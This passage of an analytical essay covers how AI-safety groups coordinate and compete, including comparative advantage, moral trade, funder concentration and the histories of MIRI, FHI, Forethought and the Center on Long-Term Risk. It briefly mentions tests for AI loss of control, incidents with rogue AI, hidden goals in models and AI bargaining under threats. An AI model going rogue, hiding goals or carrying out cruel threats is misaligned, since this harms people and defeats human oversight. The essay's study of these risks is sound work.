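| Large institute | 3 | 9 |

If the example group and the institute each divide the year evenly between testing devices and giving briefings, together they complete 30 tests and 66 briefings. If the example group instead only tests devices, while the institute tests for two months and gives briefings for ten, they still complete 30 tests but give 90 briefings. The example group has what economists call a comparative advantage in testing, because it gives up only one briefing for every test it runs, whereas the institute gives up three.

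The 24 extra briefings are a gain only if officials want them. Specialising also makes each group depend on the other, so if the example group lost its funding, most of the testing would stop. The institute might therefore keep a few of its own people practised in testing.

Differences in values can also make cooperation worthwhile. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines a vegetarian who agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if a friend who cares about poverty gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for something they think matters much more. Similarly, an AI-risk group that wants to prevent extreme suffering might help another group with its tests for loss of control. In return, the other group could add tests of whether an AI system would carry out cruel threats.

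Groups that oppose each other can still both gain from a deal. Suppose one group plans to spend $100,000 campaigning for an AI licensing bill and another plans to spend the same against it. If the campaigns would cancel out, both groups would do better to spend the $200,000 on the security of AI models. A deal can work even if each group thinks its own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each would then expect the two campaigns together to do as much good as $50,000 of its own campaigning without opposition. Both would therefore prefer the deal if they think a dollar spent on security does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar spent on their own campaign.

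Ord identifies two problems of trust between groups that make a deal. Each has to know that the other will keep its promise, and they can handle this with receipts or a deposit that a group loses if it cheats. Each also has to know what the other would have done without the deal, which no contract can establish. A group might exaggerate the campaign it had planned to get a better bargain. Ord thinks the second problem is smallest in deals that last a year or less between people who trust one another's word.

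The best-known examples of moral trade are in politics. In 2000 and 2004, websites helped Americans in different states swap votes. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to pair donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades. For organisations that work on AI, moral trade is still mostly an idea. It can also hurt outsiders, since the people the licensing bill would have protected would lose an advocate.

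### Shared funders

Funders do much of the field's coordination because they see many groups' plans before the work starts. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates, last updated on 1 November, for the main funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion, for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
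| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money that Manifund lists for 2025. If the forecasts are right, its share for 2026 will be about 54%, or less excluding its spending on dangers other than AI. These shares are rough because Manifund calls many of its figures best guesses, some money may be listed under two funders, and Coefficient's public database omits some large grants. By November, the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants.

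Separate funders may also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn is paying the rest. Both donors support Lightcone Commons, a new scheme with an expected first round of about $45 million. It imports applications from several other funders, which should save applicants from writing the same proposal repeatedly.

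SFF asks part-time evaluators to recommend grants to its donors. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* put AI's share of the previous year's money at 86%. In 2026, twelve evaluators worked in the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. The Freedom track had expected to give $2–4 million but recommended $31 million. The head of the company that runs the process said it had caused confusion and delays, and that the company hadn't facilitated some grants the evaluators wanted.

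In response, the company consulted a panel of nine outside organisations about 30 to 35 disputed grants. Each could approve, object or abstain. The company later explained that the panel only advises, and that the company's earlier messages had wrongly suggested the panel could veto grants. The difference is important because if each of the nine had a veto and an independent 10% chance of mistakenly objecting to a good grant, together they would block 61% of good grants.

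SFF also gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for faster grants. This gives unusual projects more chances of being funded, but it could also lead to the unilateralist's curse. If all 40 considered the same harmful project and each had an independent 1% chance of approving it by mistake, the project would have a 33% chance of being funded.

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that dependence on one funder is dangerous. A single programme officer can decide whether an organisation survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. One funder's blind spots become the whole field's, and a scandal could leave everyone short of money, as the collapse of the FTX Foundation did on a smaller scale. Lewars runs an advisory firm for donors and manages a fund, so he might benefit if donors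 took his advice, a conflict he acknowledges.

He also gives the case against new funders. They would compete for the few experienced grantmakers, make worse decisions at first, and sometimes pay twice for the same work. They would also give a harmful project more chances to find a backer. If each funder has an independent 5% chance of backing such a project, the chance that at least one does is 10% with two funders and 54% with fifteen. But more funders would also miss fewer good projects. If each has an independent 30% chance of turning one down, the chance that three funders all do is only about 3%.

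Lewars replies that a few large funders who share information would hardly be unilateralists. That seems right, but he is wrong that none of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues discuss puts one person in charge. They consider letting the tallest person decide, and find that this greatly reduces the losses, though they don't expect anyone to adopt the rule. Their model does support his broader view that several people who share information do better than one.

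The example group can't fix the funding market, but it can limit how much it depends on any one donor. If one funder supplies 80% of its $3 million and leaves, the group can keep only two of its ten researchers. A second large funder would help only if its money came from a different donor.

### Meetings, statements and published plans

Private meetings let people discuss unfinished results, hiring plans and doubts about a company that they wouldn't put in print. But these meetings also exclude newcomers and make it easier for attendees to pick up each other's mistakes. Buhl suggests that leaders of several organisations practise responding to an invented crisis together, to see how the others work under pressure. The example group could try this with little extra work by using its incident scenarios.

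Joint statements show outsiders that the signatories agree. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, credit the wide coverage of the 2023 statement on extinction largely to the heads of AI companies who signed it. The statement named no policy, which made it easier for rivals to sign. A group that wants a joint statement to call for a particular law will usually have to accept fewer signatures.

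Published plans probably do more to prevent duplication, because anyone can read them and see what is missing. In September 2026, Coefficient opened a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, with a list of projects it wants to fund. SFF has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. The example group's staff should read the prize's terms before drafting their contract for evaluators, since the companies might otherwise face two incompatible sets of rules.

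### Unity or variety?

Some groups want to pause AI development, while others work with the companies doing it. Campos and Schiff report the arguments on each side. People who support cooperation argue that OpenAI and Anthropic take the risk more seriously than competitors such as Meta. Many also want to use advanced AI models for safety research until the models can do that research themselves. Supporters of a pause answer that these two companies have done the most to accelerate dangerous AI, and doubt that their safety research makes up for it. They think safety is a much harder problem, and that developers should stop until a solution is in sight.

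The sides disagree even about past events. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, once gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics say the grant helped the company succeed and so sped up AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given the funder some influence over OpenAI's safety work. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can check.

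The two kinds of group can hinder each other. A company may point to its friendly evaluators when a legislator proposes a ban, and an aggressive campaign may make the company deny evaluators access. Campos and Schiff warn that friendships and working ties with AI companies may discourage funders from supporting measures the companies would find hostile. Some funders have taken precautions against financial conflicts of interest. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies, and Coefficient said in October that by default it will give away any shares it receives when it invests in AI companies.

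Radical and moderate groups can also help each other. Sociologists call it a radical flank effect when radical activists change how people respond to moderate ones. For example, a company that fears a ban may become more willing to accept inspections. Campos and Schiff give the example of Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner who combined public pressure on firms such as Revlon with frequent talks with their employees, and won concrete changes. But research has found that radicals can also harm the moderates' cause, and one campaigner's success doesn't show which effect is more common.

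Suppose a campaign for a halt and a programme of work with companies are worth 10 units each if they don't interfere with each other. Two similar campaigns for a halt would be worth only 14 together, because they would approach many of the same officials. One project of each kind is then better as long as interference reduces their combined value by less than 6 units. Having both kinds of project also covers more scenarios.

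Variety among organisations is most valuable when their mistakes are independent, just as a majority vote is more reliable when voters' errors are independent. Ten organisations that share a donor, a social circle and a reading list provide less variety than ten unconnected ones. Campos and Schiff note that the AI-risk field has built close ties with AI companies but has largely failed to form coalitions with researchers who study bias, privacy and other present harms. Both groups often want independent audits and more openness from companies, so they could work together on these without agreeing on which danger is greater.

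Groups that favour different routes can coordinate while keeping separate plans. They can warn one another before a major announcement, share evidence about what companies are doing, and avoid telling officials that nobody serious disagrees with them. The example group could send its draft contract to a campaigner for a pause, a company's safety staff and a researcher who studies present harms. If the campaigner thinks a clause would help a company avoid regulation and the safety staff think the same clause would expose trade secrets, the group could publish both objections alongside it.

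## How have real organisations chosen, and what came of it?

The example group's projects are invented, so they have no real results to study. MIRI has worked on advanced AI since 2000 and has changed its main strategy at least five times. Few small groups in the field have left such a long record of what they chose and why.

### It began by trying to hurry

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI as the Singularity Institute. In a January 2024 strategy update, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality (MIRI, 2024). When Yudkowsky looked into how to make such AI friendly, he decided this assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

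The founders seem to have wanted a good future both before and after 2003, but one belief about how minds work had led them to push in a direction they now consider disastrous. By MIRI's present standards, it was lucky that a new nonprofit with three founders had little power to speed anything up.

### The 2011 plan

From about 2006 to 2012, the Singularity Institute mainly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in better reasoning. Its *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) put research first and set out three core strategies: solve open problems in the theory of Friendly AI, bring in more people and money, and run the organisation better.

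The institute's yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, already drew about 1,000 people, and its website LessWrong had over 100,000 visitors a month. The institute hoped that some of them would become donors and a few would become researchers. Around that time, a critic complained that years of essays on rationality hadn't yet brought in one full-time researcher on Friendly AI. A supporter replied that more and more talented mathematicians and programmers were showing interest, but that there wasn't much of a research programme for them to join.

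If donations grew by $500,000 a year, the institute would hire two more full-time researchers. It would also run a two-week summer programme for gifted young mathematicians and programmers, offer large prizes, host professors on sabbatical and hold workshops. At the example group's $300,000 per researcher, the two researchers alone would cost $600,000, more than the whole increase in donations.

The institute called itself the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also studied these risks, but as one subject among several. The plan mentions it as a possible partner for workshops. If the institute's claim was roughly true, choosing the right research problem mattered more, because few others would be working on that problem if the institute didn't.

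The Singularity Institute (2011) announced the plan online, and readers welcomed its openness. One, who had already given $500 that year, gave another $500 because of the plan. But the institute was still trying to define the problems it was raising money to solve, and another reader asked why it would offer prizes before stating the problems precisely enough for outsiders to attempt. A third thought that stating them would be by far the hardest part.

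The institute carried out some of the plan. It wanted another organisation to take over its training in rationality, and the Center for Applied Rationality did so in 2012. The institute also sold the Summit, and took its present name in 2013. The plan lists many tasks, down to keeping a donor database up to date, but it does not name any result that would have shown that Friendly AI theory was a bad bet.

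### Research that was too slow

In 2013 MIRI made "Agent Foundations" its main work. This is the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would think and choose, for example when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. MIRI also wanted the young alignment field outside MIRI to start well. Its best-known result, from 2016, was a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

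Meanwhile, AI companies were making progress by training large neural networks, whose inner workings nobody designs. A theory of ideal reasoners is hard to apply to such systems. In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to alignment research that involved more engineering. Bourgon's history doesn't give a reason for the change.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that this research had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI had kept most of the research private by default since 2018, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the ideas were bad, the team was too small, or the two men had given up too soon.

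MIRI then spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, while supporting some research on a smaller scale and helping to set up shared offices for other groups. It spent at least $5.4 million a year, or at least $10.8 million in total. Large donations in 2020 and 2021 let it do this without a fundraiser. A group that relied on one grant at a time would probably have had to choose a plan sooner or close.

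Bourgon explained MIRI's pessimism in a 2023 statement to a US Senate forum on AI, writing that after more than a decade of work, humanity was nowhere near solving alignment and might need several generations to do it. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers gave dates for human-level AI, with a median of 9 years away and a mean of 14.6, which was raised by one outlier of 52 years. If alignment takes generations and human-level AI is 9 years away, it is hard to justify continuing the same research.

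Many alignment researchers think that work on present systems is making progress, whereas MIRI thinks most of it misses the central difficulties. If those researchers are right, MIRI moved some of the field's most experienced people away from a problem that was becoming easier to study.

### From mathematics to public warning

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 because it had lost hope in research and become more hopeful about governments. Without the second reason, it might have closed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives both reasons, and Bourgon's update describes what had happened. Some staff found GPT-4 more capable than they had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Leading scientists and the heads of AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened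 the Senate forum by asking Bourgon and the other guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) describes the objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked even less likely to work.

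One staff member disagreed in a footnote to the update. This person accepted a short push on policy, but thought research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the longer run. They wanted more experiments and technical work on safety standards, aimed at regulators, scientific advisers and decision-makers in AI companies. They didn't expect much regulatory success within one to three years.

One reader also questioned whether people hired for their technical knowledge could do outreach. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. MIRI dealt with the first worry by hiring. By the end of 2025 it had about seven full-time communications staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and a separate team for technical governance research. Nobody seems to have measured how many potential researchers MIRI discouraged.

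In 2025 the governance team published the research agenda that compares four scenarios and favours a halt, and MIRI warned that its own staff would make progress on only a small part of it. In September Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In its December appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) reported that the book had reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list and that millions had seen interviews with its authors. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking.

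This is good evidence that the message reached people, but much weaker evidence that they will act on it. MIRI wrote that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and that it was not yet clear how much its conversations would lead to action. It also planned to hire someone to measure which arguments work.

The appeal tested whether donors would pay for the new strategy. MIRI had spent about $7.1 million in 2025, and its central budget estimate for 2026 was $8 million, about 40% of it for outreach. It asked for $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the appeal raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Of roughly 350 donors, 195 were new. Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Hundreds of people supported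 the strategy, but MIRI owes its present financial security mostly to these two donors, who gave about 79% of the $16.3 million total.

By June 2026 MIRI was publishing a daily news service on AI. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) says the service covers jobs, privacy and other topics in the hope that readers who come for those will also listen to the argument about extinction. The same newsletter lists six new governance papers, a newspaper article calling for a US-led halt, and many interviews. It also quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said in April that the Senate had held no serious discussion of the existential threat.

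The mood changed in the autumn. In a statement that MIRI's leaders endorsed, Aaron Scher wrote that MIRI had warned of extinction for over two decades but the policy world had only recently become aware of the danger. In another post, *Meeting the moment*, MIRI announced that the global conversation on AI had begun, and pointed to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls from AI executives and over a thousand employees for a slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. MIRI did not directly cause any of these. It may have influenced some of the people involved, since its ideas have circulated in the AI companies for years, but the incidents would have alarmed people even if nobody had written a book. No major government has agreed to a halt.

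### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Its researchers worked on AI, pandemics, the ethics of the far future and how to reason about all of them. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* there, and Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk. The institute also started a research programme on AI governance, which became an independent organisation in 2021.

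The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, though its researchers had not lost faith in the work. By the institute's own account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg, who had worked there for most of its life, wrote in its final report that the institute hadn't put enough effort into university politics or its relations with the faculty. The faculty has said much less in public, so this is mainly the institute's version.

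A university gave the institute a respected name and contact with scholars in many fields, which probably made people more willing to consider its stranger ideas. But university officials who didn't share the institute's priorities could stop it from hiring. MIRI could replace most of its strategy in 2023 without outside approval. The example group would keep that freedom as an independent nonprofit. Before joining any university, it should find out who would control its money and contracts.

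### Forethought

Forethought started in mid-2024, a few months after the Oxford institute closed, and names the institute as a model. Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded it to study how the world could get through the arrival of superintelligence and reach a very good future. In its launch statement, Forethought says many problems other than alignment, such as the risk of dictatorship and the rights of digital minds, are especially neglected.

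Forethought works in almost the opposite way to MIRI. It wants to stay small, hire from the handful of people with the best record on such questions, and let senior researchers follow their own judgement. It writes mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and governments. MIRI needs to persuade a large part of the public, whereas Forethought could succeed if twenty of the right people read an essay. Such a small readership also makes its influence harder for outsiders to see.

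When Forethought launched in 2025, it had enough money from two wealthy donors to last until about March 2026, was seeking another $1–2 million, and wasn't actively hiring. By its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it was partway through a hiring round and seeking $3.9 million. It had enough to cover its basic budget until mid-December 2026, and wanted more to expand its work on preventing coups that rely on AI, move into new areas such as digital rights and space governance, and bring other people into the field. Its main outputs so far are essays, including the series on flourishing, and interviews, such as one in which its researchers discuss how SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity.

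Forethought has published a central belief behind its plan, that the most likely time for AI to take over most AI research was two to eight years after Forethought's launch. This helps readers understand its choices, but the forecast would be hard to prove wrong because Forethought didn't say how likely it thought an earlier or later date was. If automation came in 2036, for example, that wouldn't show that the forecast was bad.

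### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk began in 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute. Its projects have changed since then, but it has kept its unusual goal of preventing suffering on an astronomical scale. In its 2025 review, it reported that it had narrowed its research to AI personas (the characters that AI models take on) and "safe Pareto improvements" (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025).

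These are changes to how parties bargain that leave nobody worse off, however the bargaining goes. For example, an AI system that expects threats could commit itself to treat the loss of a worthless token exactly as it would real harm. An extortioner could then get the same concessions by threatening the token, and nobody would suffer if the talks failed.

The Center was seeking $400,000 to expand in 2026 and keep twelve months of reserves. After recent major changes of leadership, it had put some of its effort in 2025 into becoming stable again. It also planned to hire someone to work with supporters with contacts in AI companies, which could be a practical way to get its ideas into those companies.

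Its results are even harder to observe than Forethought's. Advanced AI systems aren't yet bargaining with one another over astronomical stakes, and if they do avoid a cruel outcome, it will be very hard to tell whether a paper from 2025 was the reason. The study of personas is easier to check, because researchers can already test how a model's character affects its behaviour.

### How much four cases can show

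There is no comparison case to show how MIRI would have done if it had kept doing mathematics after 2020, or how the Future of Humanity Institute would have done outside Oxford. The four groups also influenced one another. MIRI planned workshops with the Future of Humanity Institute, Forethought later used that institute as a model, and many of the same donors and writers were involved with several of the groups. Their histories therefore provide less evidence than four independent cases would.

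Most of the record comes from the groups themselves, often when they were asking for money. In its 2025 appeal, MIRI described its main work from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research to make smarter-than-human AI possible without catastrophe. In its update a year earlier, it had said that it first tried to speed up AI and later spent about six years mainly building communities. The shorter version was probably a convenient summary for donors, but someone who read only that would miss the early attempt to speed up AI, the most instructive mistake in MIRI's history.

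Groups also choose how much to report. When MIRI (2024) published an end-of-year update, a reader complained that it had almost no details of what MIRI had done that year. A staff member agreed, explained that much of the year had gone into hiring and preparation, and said it was reasonable for donors to wait. After MIRI (2025) published its appeal, another reader asked why a rational donor should choose MIRI over other organisations with similar aims.

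MIRI can also be harsh about itself, and says on its history page that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". But that verdict depends on its belief that extinction is the default outcome. Someone who thinks alignment is going fairly well could conclude from the same twenty years that MIRI helped to found a successful field, then abandoned it.

Failed groups are mostly missing from the record. Suppose 20 groups publish their strategies and 20 don't, and publishing brings in more donations but has no effect on AI risk. If 10 of the groups that publish survive and only 5 of the others do, two thirds of the survivors will have published. Someone who interviewed only the survivors could easily conclude that publishing a strategy makes a group more effective.

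### Habits worth copying

The cases still support a few modest habits, mostly because these take little effort and each group's troubles show why they could help. MIRI made its biggest changes after it came to believe that intelligence doesn't guarantee morality, that alignment research was too slow, and that governments might listen. A group that writes down such beliefs can notice sooner when one of them turns out to be wrong. In 2024 MIRI published its beliefs, the results of its staff poll and a colleague's dissent, which is more than most groups do, but it didn't say what would make it change course again. The signs in this table are invented examples of what such a statement could include.

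| Belief behind MIRI's 2024 strategy | A sign that it may be wrong |
|---|---|
| Alignment research won't succeed in time | Independent teams repeatedly find goals that other researchers have hidden in advanced models |
| Governments might agree to a halt | By the end of 2028, no major government has proposed negotiations on one |
| Outreach makes a halt more likely | Officials who receive briefings are no more willing to support a halt than similar officials who don't |

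Even a clear sign wouldn't settle the matter, because supporters could reply that hidden goals in a test are easier to find than goals a system acquired by itself. But they would have to make that argument openly and explain why they hadn't made it when they chose the sign.

Writing the 2011 plan took its main author over 100 hours, and colleagues spent dozens more. At the example group's rates, 100 hours cost about $15,000, or 0.5% of its yearly budget. That seems worth paying every couple of years, but not every time a new forecast comes out.

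The group should also decide how soon it would act on bad news. MIRI took almost four years to give up on its 2017 research, then more than two years to settle on something else. If AI can do the work of the best AI researchers in 2027, the example group won't have time for even one such cycle. It could shorten the cycle by keeping enough money to survive a change of plan, as MIRI did, and by partly preparing a second project.

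A group whose past outreach had no comparison group can sometimes create one for future outreach. MIRI gave away 1,000 electronic copies of its book in autumn 2026. The example group could choose 200 legislative staff, offer a briefing to a random half of them, and ask everyone the same questions three months later. If 30% of those not offered a briefing supported inspections of AI companies, support among those offered one would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The test would therefore miss a small effect, and people might say they support something without voting for it. The group would still learn more about its briefings from this test than from a list of people who said they enjoyed them.
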